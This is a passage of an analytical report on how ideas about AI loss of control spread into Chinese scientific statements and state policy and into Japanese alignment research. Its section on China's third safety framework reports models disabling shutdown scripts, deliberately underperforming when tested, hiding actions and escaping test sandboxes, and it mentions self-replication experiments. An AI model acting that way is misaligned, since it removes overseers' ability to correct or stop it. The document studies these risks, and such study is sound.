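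His main argument is about who should pay for safety. In July 2024 he led the drafting of a report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. Economists use "public good" for something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid, such as a lighthouse. Private companies tend to spend too little on such things because others get much of the benefit. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models is an example. The report recommended that governments fund such tools and share them widely.

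Two months later, the Venice signers made "global public good" their central idea. The public record doesn't settle whether the idea started on the Chinese or the Western side. It looks Chinese, and Xue was one of the Venice signers, but the Ditchley statement of October 2023, which Xue did not sign, had already called AI safety 全球的共同利益 ("a common interest of the whole world") and asked for public and private money and wide sharing of results. Wherever it started, the idea is about how governments should respond to the danger and is not evidence that the danger exists.

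Yao, Zhang and Xue all trained in the United States, but Xue and Yao moved to China before Western AI safety was much more than a few people writing online, so they did not learn Bostrom's arguments as students. Their American careers probably mattered more for the fluent English and friends abroad they gained, which made them natural people to invite. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI and one of the four China-based signers at Ditchley, had already discussed *Human Compatible* with Russell at a Chinese AI conference.

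### Whether the signers mean it

Some people suspect that Chinese signatures are for show. China's government has an obvious motive to sign, since it fears exclusion from international rule-making. Sheehan could not tell whether it signed a declaration on AI risk at the British summit in November 2023 out of real concern or to avoid being left out. Singer and two co-authors are more confident about the scientists. They think that the experts who set up China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, including Yao and Xue, are genuinely worried, while the state supports them mainly because it wants to take part. Singer's co-authors are not quite outsiders, though. Oliver Guest and Heide wrote the guide to safety dialogues together, and Karson Elmgren contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

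China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises a different objection, that Western researchers and companies imagine a convergence with China that doesn't exist. Its main example is a pledge by Chinese companies about AI *anquan*, a word that can mean many things. The joint statements are less open to this objection because their Chinese texts are specific. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, told readers in its report on the Shanghai statement, *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (古 2025), that AI more intelligent than people might 脱离人类控制 ("escape human control").

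There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that Fu Ying leads, argues that defining AI risk has become an area of international competition. Its author sees the American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models as part of that competition. Chinese scientists who sign statements about extinction are therefore taking one of at least two positions found at Tsinghua.

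The usual reply, that many of the warnings are in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, is weaker than it appears for these signers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this argument from statements by Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, but only Huang signed any of the first four dialogue statements. Yao gave his "new species" warning in Shanghai, but at a conference with many foreign guests. Xue and Zeng appeared in April 2026 on an American panel about existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, although Duff notes that Chinese sites then covered it.

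The participants' actions after the meetings are better evidence. They presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and again in Shanghai. In July 2025 Yao also joined Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. It is unclear from the official summary which risks they discussed. Still, the participants would not have needed to lobby the Chinese government if they were only performing for foreigners. Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that governments, including China's, have used the statements in making policy.

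Prestige is a more plausible motive than deception. Signers' names appear next to those of Turing Award winners, and less famous signers have more to gain from this. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that this motive is most likely where someone's interest is recent and shallow. It is a less likely motive for Yao, who raised the subject before ChatGPT made it fashionable and already had a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. But he has an institutional interest, since he has promoted Shanghai as a world centre for AI safety governance and runs an institute there.

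Prestige makes a signature weaker evidence even if the signer is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist at one of these meetings would sign 90% of the time if AI were dangerous, and 75% of the time even if it were not, because everyone else was signing. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that AI was dangerous should then raise that estimate to only about 55% after seeing the signature.

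Some signers had also contributed research. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who signed in Shanghai, had reported with colleagues in December 2024 that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves. The American model succeeded in 50% of trials and the Chinese model in 90%. The team had told the models to copy themselves and given them the necessary tools, so the tests did not show that a model would try to escape. But the results are better evidence about control than Pan's signature, because the models could have failed.

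## How loss of control entered Chinese state policy

Several of the Chinese signers also advise their government, which has gradually adopted some of the same language. In 2018, official writing on AI *anquan* was mostly about hackers, foreign chips and public opinion. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned about models that refuse to shut down.

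| Date | Text | Issued by | On control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI security white paper | CAICT, a state think tank | China needs "secure and controllable" chips and algorithms |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | Expert committee of the science ministry | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Companies must assess *anquan*, mainly of political content |
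| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Communist Party leadership | China needs a system to supervise AI *anquan* |
| September 2024 | Safety framework 1.0 | TC260 | Loss of control is one of many risks |
| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | TC260 and the cyber emergency centre | Preventing loss of control is a principle |
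| July 2026 | Shanghai speech | Xi Jinping | Measures must forestall loss of control |
| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | TC260 | Some models have resisted shutdown |

### What "controllable" used to mean

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote the 2018 white paper, which begins with foreign worries. *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), DigiChina's partial translation, traces concern about safe and ethical AI from Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a set of 23 guidelines from a conference in California that year. It also recommends making AI consistent with human values, avoiding an arms race between countries and sharing the prosperity AI creates, all of which closely match items on the Asilomar list.

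The Asilomar Principles also cover human control, self-improving systems and catastrophic risk. The translated excerpts do not discuss these subjects, and even recommend international research to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence. The national security risks they describe are military risks and threats to the political system, for example through public opinion. The researchers also thought AI could counter the political threats by helping the state censor harmful content and monitor what people say online. Western warnings about AI had therefore reached a state think tank by 2018, but its researchers used them mostly to introduce other concerns.

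In the white paper, "secure and controllable" describes sensors, chips and basic algorithms that China could develop itself, so that foreign suppliers would no longer have a "stranglehold" on its industry. Sheehan thinks that senior leaders meant something similar when they said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggests that they wanted sovereign control over the technology and were not asking whether people could control the systems themselves. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

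The slogan might have an older root in cybernetics. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who led much of China's missile programme, wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), and the Chinese name for cybernetics, 控制论, means "theory of control". But this is speculation based on an ordinary shared word. Even if the slogan came from Qian, its origin would not be fully separate, because he too built on Wiener's work.

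### From an ethics code to the Party's agenda

In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan, published six Ethical Norms, one of which included a demand that AI always stay under human control. The norms were one ministry's guidance and did not necessarily reflect the Party leadership's views. The Peking University paper on AGI risk had come out three months earlier. Gao Wen, one of its authors, had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior officials. Gao may have helped spread the idea, but the wording could equally have come from the Asilomar Principles or the older slogan. The demand for human control predates ChatGPT and the joint statements.

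Binding rules dealt with matters other than loss of control. The CAC, China's main internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2021 and 2022, and on generative AI in July 2023. Companies had to assess the *anquan* of their systems, but according to Singer and colleagues the assessments focused on preventing politically sensitive content. The regulator also softened its 2023 draft to give development and *anquan* equal weight, because the Party wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

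Xi repeated the demand for human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The plenum did not define the word, but it put the clause in a passage on public safety that also covers disasters, food, medicines and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not chatbots that criticise the Party.

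Official commentators disagreed about what these threats were. An explainer published with the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. In the People's Daily, a senior official from Jiangsu province instead called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

Top leaders became more explicit in 2025. At Davos that January, Ding Xuexiang, one of seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he also compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver needs to accelerate with confidence. In April, a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency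 response.

### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260, under the guidance of the CAC, has set out official thinking in the most detail. Its first framework, from September 2024, already had "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The second added a principle about trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the second framework proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered policy's new coverage of existential risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, one of the most important changes.

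Sheehan and Singer conclude that the second framework was meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to work on Chinese technical standards. The evidence for a foreign audience was that the first two versions both had official English translations and that TC260 described the first as a way to carry out Xi's global initiative.

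The third framework, of September 2026, goes furthest. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a state institute for internet research and a CAC data centre among the bodies that drafted it. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. In a separate box, the committee describes three kinds of behaviour:

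- Some models changed or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could finish a task.
- Some noticed that they were being tested, and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 attributes these cases to "industry reports" without naming any. Palisade Research and Apollo Research, two Western groups, had published well-known examples of the first two. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers about human extinction had attracted attention in China. The committee was therefore probably relying on much of the same evidence as Western researchers, so its warning adds little to it.

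The same chapter covers models that produce illegal content and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. The committee classifies all of these as *anquan* risks and describes innovation as the first priority. The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick. He explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the third version puts more emphasis on AI agents because their actions can now affect the physical world.

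TC260 also copied from Xi. The preface opens with part of a sentence from his Shanghai speech, and the principle on loss of control reproduces his call for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The Chinese wording is the same as in the official bilingual text of the speech, so the two texts should count as one opinion on this point. Xi's list of measures had already appeared in the account of the 2025 Politburo session.

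Influence seems to have gone the other way as well. In Shanghai, Xi warned of "inherent and secondary risks", and several foreign analysts noticed that the phrase was new. Wen's history of the framework shows that TC260 had used "inherent" for risks within the technology in 2024 and in 2025 had added "secondary" risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. Xi's speechwriters had probably read the committee's work or consulted the same experts.

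### Machines escaping people, or society escaping the Party

On the weekend before TC260 published its third framework, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay with a different emphasis. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen listed six main risks of AI, including one to the security of China's political regime. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) contrasts this concern for the regime with American fears that AI could become uncontrollable and threaten humanity. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the aim of preserving the Party's control.

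If Chen's essay represents official thinking, Chinese leaders who speak of losing control mostly fear that the Party will lose control of society, and foreigners may be mistaking a policy on political stability for concern about AI risk. The record of legislation supports this view, since Sheehan and Singer found that China had introduced its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. Arcesati doubts that the available signals show worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. She points to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, that seems to define human control broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in the age of AI.

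But fear of political unrest does not explain the technical details well. A model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem even if everything it writes is politically acceptable. The Third Plenum also listed AI *anquan* separately from online content. Arcesati thinks Xi's word 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") probably refers to AI systems going wrong. He had used the term in January 2026 about future technologies in general, but she calls this his first known use of it for AI in particular.

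Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The two concerns overlap because the Party cannot control a machine that no human can control. They differ when a machine obeys people whom the Party opposes. Chen would see an obedient model that helped protesters organise as a danger, but it would not be a loss of control in Bostrom's sense. Chen's ministry protects the political system and TC260 writes technical standards, so the two bodies may well use the same word for different fears.

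Some officials and advisers do not separate these concerns. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, described the second framework as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang was explaining a government framework on the regulator's own website, which limits how much the remark supports the claim that AI threatens humanity.

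### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association, which represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, followed a foreign example. At the British summit in November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States announced government institutes for advanced AI safety. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responding to remarks by Max Tegmark were enthusiastic about a Chinese equivalent. Singer and colleagues describe months of rumours after that, while groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutes and websites. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

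The association finally appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It was a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, an industry ministry centre with little record in AI, may have been included to represent development. Fu Ying wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department provided it.

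In June 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association had no evident staff or budget of its own, while Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

Singer and colleagues see the association as an example of AI safety ideas from abroad spreading naturally into a different political system. The order of events supports this view, and the founders' launch document also cited other countries' safety institutes as a reason to cooperate. Similarly, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments after companies elsewhere made comparable ones at a summit in Seoul.

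When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders asked for early warning of systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". They kept this concern while other governments were dropping it, which is some evidence that they held it sincerely and were not just following fashion.

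It is less clear that the idea convinced the state. If Chinese leaders had set up the association because they feared a catastrophe, they would probably have given it money and the power to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues share this doubt. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical of the experts' influence and finds that many academic debates seem to have had little effect on policy. The CAC instead kept its influence through TC260's annual frameworks.

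The demand for human control also entered official documents two years before the British summit, so the foreign institutes cannot be its source. There were probably two routes into policy, through internationally connected professors and through the internet regulator and its standards committee. The routes now overlap. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen's deputies on TC260's new AI safety group include a researcher from the police ministry and officials from two cybersecurity bodies.

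Singer and colleagues present the spread of ideas as good for cooperation. It may be, but it also makes official Chinese agreement weaker evidence.

Even if AI could never escape control, the Chinese state would have foreign policy reasons to voice concern about the risk. In Shanghai, Xi celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, offered developing countries 5,000 training places, and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a reference to American chip controls. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, thinks Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns as their country's models catch up. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

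### A medium-low priority

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that, unlike most official texts, ranked the dangers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT considered each risk's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in AGI "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very severe, it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which were less severe but much more likely.

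The ranking depends on how one combines severity with likelihood. If losing control could kill all eight billion people on Earth, even a one-in-a-million chance in a given year would mean an expected 8,000 deaths. Multiplying severity by likelihood would therefore put loss of control well above most data leaks. CAICT must have given more weight to likelihood, or limited how much severity could count. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the danger. Most of the experts with honours in Zeng and Sun's survey took a similar position.

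The ranking is useful because TC260's second framework covers nearly 30 risks, and a list that long does not show which ones officials would fund. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese tests focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. This is evidence from a state think tank that China and the West had different priorities.

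CAICT's priorities may have changed since. In February 2026 it added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new areas. By September, TC260 was treating resistance to shutdown as something that had already happened. A group that ranked the risk low because it was unlikely in the near term would have reason to rank it higher after reports of such resistance.

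### How the state biases the evidence

Chinese scholars have reasons to echo official concern. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Since July 2026, anyone seeking a grant to study loss of control has been able to quote Xi. A warning from a Chinese professor is therefore weaker evidence now than it was in 2018, though this does not make the research insincere.

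People in China also face pressure not to voice some concerns. According to Sheehan, advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development in September 2026. Scientists who want China to stop building more powerful models are therefore arguing against national policy. Those who think the greatest danger is an unaccountable government with powerful AI have even more reason to stay quiet, and editors have already removed criticism of the Party from translated American essays.

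It is hard to measure how much opinion is withheld, because people who keep quiet leave no record. But scholars can at least discuss stopping some AI projects. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that China's cabinet should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival. Because his proposal would give the state more power, it does not show that scholars could as easily propose limits on the state's own use of AI.

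Pressure to agree and pressure to keep quiet affect the evidence differently. In an invented example, scholars who can speak freely publicly warn about loss of control 30% of the time if the danger is real and 15% of the time if it is not, so one warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. If half of all scholars would repeat the official concern whatever they believed, those percentages would become 65% and 57.5%, and a warning would multiply the odds by only 1.13.

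Now suppose that nobody repeats the official line, but half of the scholars who would have given a warning keep quiet. The share who warn falls to 15% if the danger is real and 7.5% if it isn't, so a warning still doubles the odds that the danger is real. But a scholar's silence now lowers those odds by only about 8%, compared with about 18% if everyone could speak freely. This assumes that the pressure to keep quiet is equally strong whether or not the danger is real.

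Early opinions are therefore especially useful evidence of what Chinese scholars themselves think. When Zhao Tingyang and Zhou Zhihua warned about superintelligence and strong AI in 2018, no leader had told scholars to worry about AI escaping control. Tan Tieniu and Lin Huimin dismissed strong AI in 2022, before Xi had endorsed human control of AI. A senior Chinese scientist who publicly dismissed loss of control today would contradict Xi, so such a dismissal would be more surprising than another warning.

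## Japanese researchers and AI alignment

Koskinen, director of the volunteer group AI Safety Tokyo, writes in the 2026 overview *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that Chinese leaders now speak publicly about losing control of AI, but that Japanese politicians have barely heard of the idea. Concern about AI risk in Japan comes mostly from a small group of researchers, some of whom started out trying to build AGI. One of them, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, has written at length about how humanity might survive alongside superintelligence.

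The Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* is a long interview with Yamakawa from April 2017. He recalled becoming interested in "creative intelligence", which he now equates with AI that improves itself, in the late 1990s and learning only in the late 2000s that others had already had the idea. If he remembered correctly, he reached the main step in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion without having read Good. But he was looking back about twenty years, and the idea that a machine could improve itself does not imply that it would be dangerous.

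### Building AGI on the plan of the brain

In December 2013 Yamakawa, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of a national research institute held their first open seminar on "whole brain architecture". They planned to build AGI by connecting machine learning programs in roughly the way the brain connects its regions. One program might do the work of the visual cortex, and another that of the basal ganglia, which help animals learn from rewards. They wanted to use the brain only as a rough guide, so their approach differs from the whole-brain emulation that Bostrom describes. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit that Yamakawa co-founded and chairs, has promoted the method since 2015, according to *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021). In 2017 the initiative's official goal was to achieve AGI by about 2030.

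Yamakawa's first safety argument came from this method. He thought an AGI that resembled a human brain would more easily share human values and be easier for people to talk to. He compared this to what the Future of Life Institute called value alignment. An obvious objection is that people have human brains and still often harm one another. A rough copy of the brain might also leave out whatever makes people care about others.

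His own account of extinction risk strengthens this objection. He asked the interviewer to imagine people in a large field with only bamboo spears, who could hardly wipe one another out. Technological progress, in this analogy, is like moving them into a small room and giving each of them a bomb. The main danger, he said, is the growing number of decision-makers who can destroy humanity, and advanced AIs may join them. A brain-like AGI could be one of those AIs.

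Yamakawa suggested calculating a half-life for humanity from the number of people able to destroy it. If N people each have a small probability p of doing so in a given year, and they act independently, then

half-life ≈ ln 2 / (Np)

In Yamakawa's example, ten million people have this power. With an invented p of one in a billion, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving for 69 years. If AI gave the same power to ten times as many people, that period would fall to about seven years. He doubted that such calculations were worth much, because other people would try to stop anyone about to use the bomb.

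Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains a similar argument, but it came out a year after the interview, so Yamakawa probably did not take the argument from it. He had still been exposed to Western thinking. The general worry is older than both the paper and the interview, and he mentioned Stephen Hawking's warnings. He had also been in contact with Bostrom's institute since about 2011 or 2012, when he answered its survey on when human-level AI would arrive and guessed 2023. His argument is mostly about people misusing technology, so it supports the claim that AI could be catastrophic more than the claim that it would escape control.

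### Takahashi's limits on superintelligence

Koichi Takahashi, who helped Yamakawa lead the initiative, dealt with Bostrom's ideas more directly. In June 2018 he presented a paper in Japanese on where machine intelligence might lead, which he later translated into English. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four outcomes:

- In the singleton scenario, one superintelligence gains an advantage that no rival can overcome.
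- In the multipolar scenario, treaties or rivalry between machines prevent this, though it remains possible.
- In the ecosystem scenario, no machine can get that far ahead, but many autonomous systems depend on one another and nobody can shut them all down.
- In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

The first two come from Bostrom. But Takahashi used physics and computer science to examine what would have to be true for a singleton to emerge. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. He estimated that this limit would allow a cheap device to compute as much as a brain, but that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond that. A machine improving its hardware would also have to wait for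 physical experiments, and the speed of light limits how fast a large system can react.

He also argued that a small lead in intelligence would not let a machine dominate its rivals, because the computing needed for prediction can grow exponentially. If looking one step further ahead doubles the work, a machine with a thousand times as much computing power as its rivals can predict only about ten steps further. Takahashi did not rule out a singleton, since a machine might, with luck, turn a temporary lead into a permanent one before the others caught up.

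This is much better evidence of independent judgment than the Peking University paper's summary of Bostrom. Takahashi also seems to have disagreed with Yamakawa, who said in 2017 that AGI might go from human level to the combined intelligence of all humanity in days or months unless it hit a technical bottleneck. The ecosystem scenario matters most here because it describes a loss of control that requires neither superintelligence nor a machine that wants power. People could not switch the machines off because they would depend on them, as they already depend on the internet and power grids. Takahashi credits part of this idea to a 2017 work by Yamakawa.

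### Surviving without control

In July 2015 Yamakawa imagined a society of enhanced humans and public AIs supervised by a superintelligence. He thought it would be too complex for anyone to understand fully, but that people could still control its basic direction. He later gave up this hope.

In their 2023 paper *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity hand over its dominant position to a society of digital life forms. They use a diagram from Japanese research on accidents and failures to break the danger of mutual destruction into 17 problems, such as conflict between groups and waste of resources, and argue that digital life could solve them. For example, digital beings would have less reason to fight over resources because they could save themselves as data and stay dormant until needed. Yamakawa and Matsuo say people should raise these beings "with parental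 love" as successors. They suggest that human culture and personalities might survive in digital form, but admit that many people would find this uncomfortable.

They assume that the goal of all life is the survival of information. If so, the disappearance of biological humans would be much less of a catastrophe than most AI safety researchers think. The idea of machines as humanity's children has a Western precedent in *Mind Children* (1988) by the American roboticist Hans Moravec. The paper does not cite the book, but Yamakawa mentioned another of Moravec's ideas in the 2017 interview.

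A more serious problem comes from Yamakawa and Matsuo's reason for thinking that people could not keep control. They cite instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument that machines with almost any goal will seek survival and resources. But their peaceful society requires digital beings that accept being dormant and use few resources, so they need to explain why the argument would not apply to these beings. They propose that the beings share a common goal and monitor one another, but do not show that this arrangement would last.

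Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, proposes a research field based on the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, but might still improve its chances. Researchers would study what a superintelligence would value, look for ways to influence it, and help people adapt. His suggestions include simulating how altruism might develop among machines and making a superintelligence believe that humanity has hidden kill switches, although he warns that such tricks could destroy trust. He also gives his earlier project a new purpose by suggesting that a brain-like AGI could act as an interpreter between people and the superintelligence.

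His references show where the premise came from. Six of the 23 are to his own work, and none of the other 17 is by a Japanese author. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote four. Others are by Yudkowsky, Russell and Tegmark, and one is Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which had come out earlier that month. The 2023 paper is similar. Only three of its 53 references have Japanese first authors. Two of those are by Yamakawa himself, and the third is the work on failure analysis.

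Yamakawa has since become more hopeful about advanced AI, though not about controlling it. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he suggests that advanced AI might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. In June 2025 he published what he called a "Japan-initiated" manifesto for symbiosis between humans and AI, an aim Zeng Yi shares in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa has also proposed an "AI immune system" in which AIs monitor and control rogue ones.

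Yamakawa spent years trying to build AGI, which gave him reasons not to conclude that it will be uncontrollable. His pessimism is therefore somewhat surprising, which makes it better evidence. But he proposes preparing for superintelligence and living with it rather than stopping its development, so he gives up less by reaching this conclusion than it seems.

### The AI Alignment Network and the translated books

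Yamakawa is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese nonprofit that Takahashi chairs. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience. ALIGN's founding date is unclear. The slides *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) give September 2024, but they were for a talk in June 2024, when ALIGN was already holding webinars and study groups. September may be the date of a formal step, or a mistake.

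ALIGN's foreign connections are clearer. Takahashi's slides list Dan Hendrycks, head of the American nonprofit that organised the 2023 extinction statement, as an external adviser. In March 2023, Araya and Conjecture, a London AI safety company, held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023), Yudkowsky answered questions, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discussed AI safety in Japan and the West with Kanai.

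The organisers wrote in *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* that alignment ideas had received very little attention in Japan. Of the 65 participants, 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West, and 17 took part online. Nearly all Japanese respondents to a survey afterwards said they had learned more about alignment, and most respondents overall expressed urgency and concern. The participants who became worried there are not fully independent support for Yudkowsky's view, because their concern comes partly from his arguments.

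Translated books arrived too late to explain the earlier work:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | First whole brain architecture seminar |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in English |
| July 2015 | Yamakawa describes coexistence with superintelligence |
| February 2017 | Japanese AI researchers publish ethical guidelines |
| November 2017 | *Superintelligence* appears in Japanese |
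| June 2018 | Takahashi presents his four scenarios |
| 2021 | *Human Compatible* appears in Japanese |
| March 2023 | First Japan AI Alignment Conference |

CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) gives the Japanese title of Russell's book as AI新生, the same characters as the Chinese title. But Takahashi cited Bostrom's English edition, and Yamakawa had dealt with Bostrom's institute before either translation of Russell's book existed. As in China, the translations probably mattered more to other readers.

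Foreign donors have had little chance to influence opinion in Japan with money. Koskinen reports that ALIGN has six board members and almost no budget, and that of 20 to 25 recent grant applications by people in the Japanese AI safety community, the only successful ones were for tiny grants to cover event venues. The government's AI Safety Institute has $56 million but gives none of it to groups working on existential risk. Koskinen is trying to raise $2.1 million for the field and so has a reason to emphasize its lack of funding, but people who work unpaid are unlikely to have adopted their views for money.

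### Ethical guidelines for AI itself

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) set up an ethics committee in 2014, after accusations of sexism over a cover of its journal. *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) mostly lists ordinary professional duties, such as honesty and respect for privacy. Article 5 makes researchers responsible for keeping AI under control. More unusually, Article 9 requires AI to follow the same rules as JSAI members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

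Taken literally, Article 9 would make an AI responsible for keeping AI, including itself, under control. This resembles the Western idea of a system that helps people correct it, but the committee did not say how to build one. Matsuo (2017), who chaired the committee, explained that Article 9 was meant to start a discussion about what it would mean for AI to belong to society. He compared the article to Asimov's laws of robotics. He also mentioned the friendly robots of the Japanese cartoons *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, and a European debate about legal personhood for robots.

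The committee finished the updated text in December 2016, a month before Matsuo attended the conference that produced the Asilomar Principles, so the committee did not copy them. The article combines Asimov's idea with a Japanese view of robots as neighbours, so it is partly Japanese in origin. But it is a proposal about how AI should behave and gives no reason to think AI will be dangerous.

### Whether Japanese people fear robots less

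Many writers say Japanese people fear robots less than Westerners do. In 2017, Yamakawa pointed to the traditional belief that spirits, or *kami*, live in all things, and to cartoon robots who live among people. The organisers of the 2023 conference suggested that Buddhist and Shinto ideas lead Japanese thinkers to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default.

Surveys give little support to the claim about robots. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (Bartneck and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the respondents came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample does not represent any country well. *Does Japan really have robot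 mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but in tests of unconscious associations both groups linked robots with weapons more strongly than they linked people with weapons.

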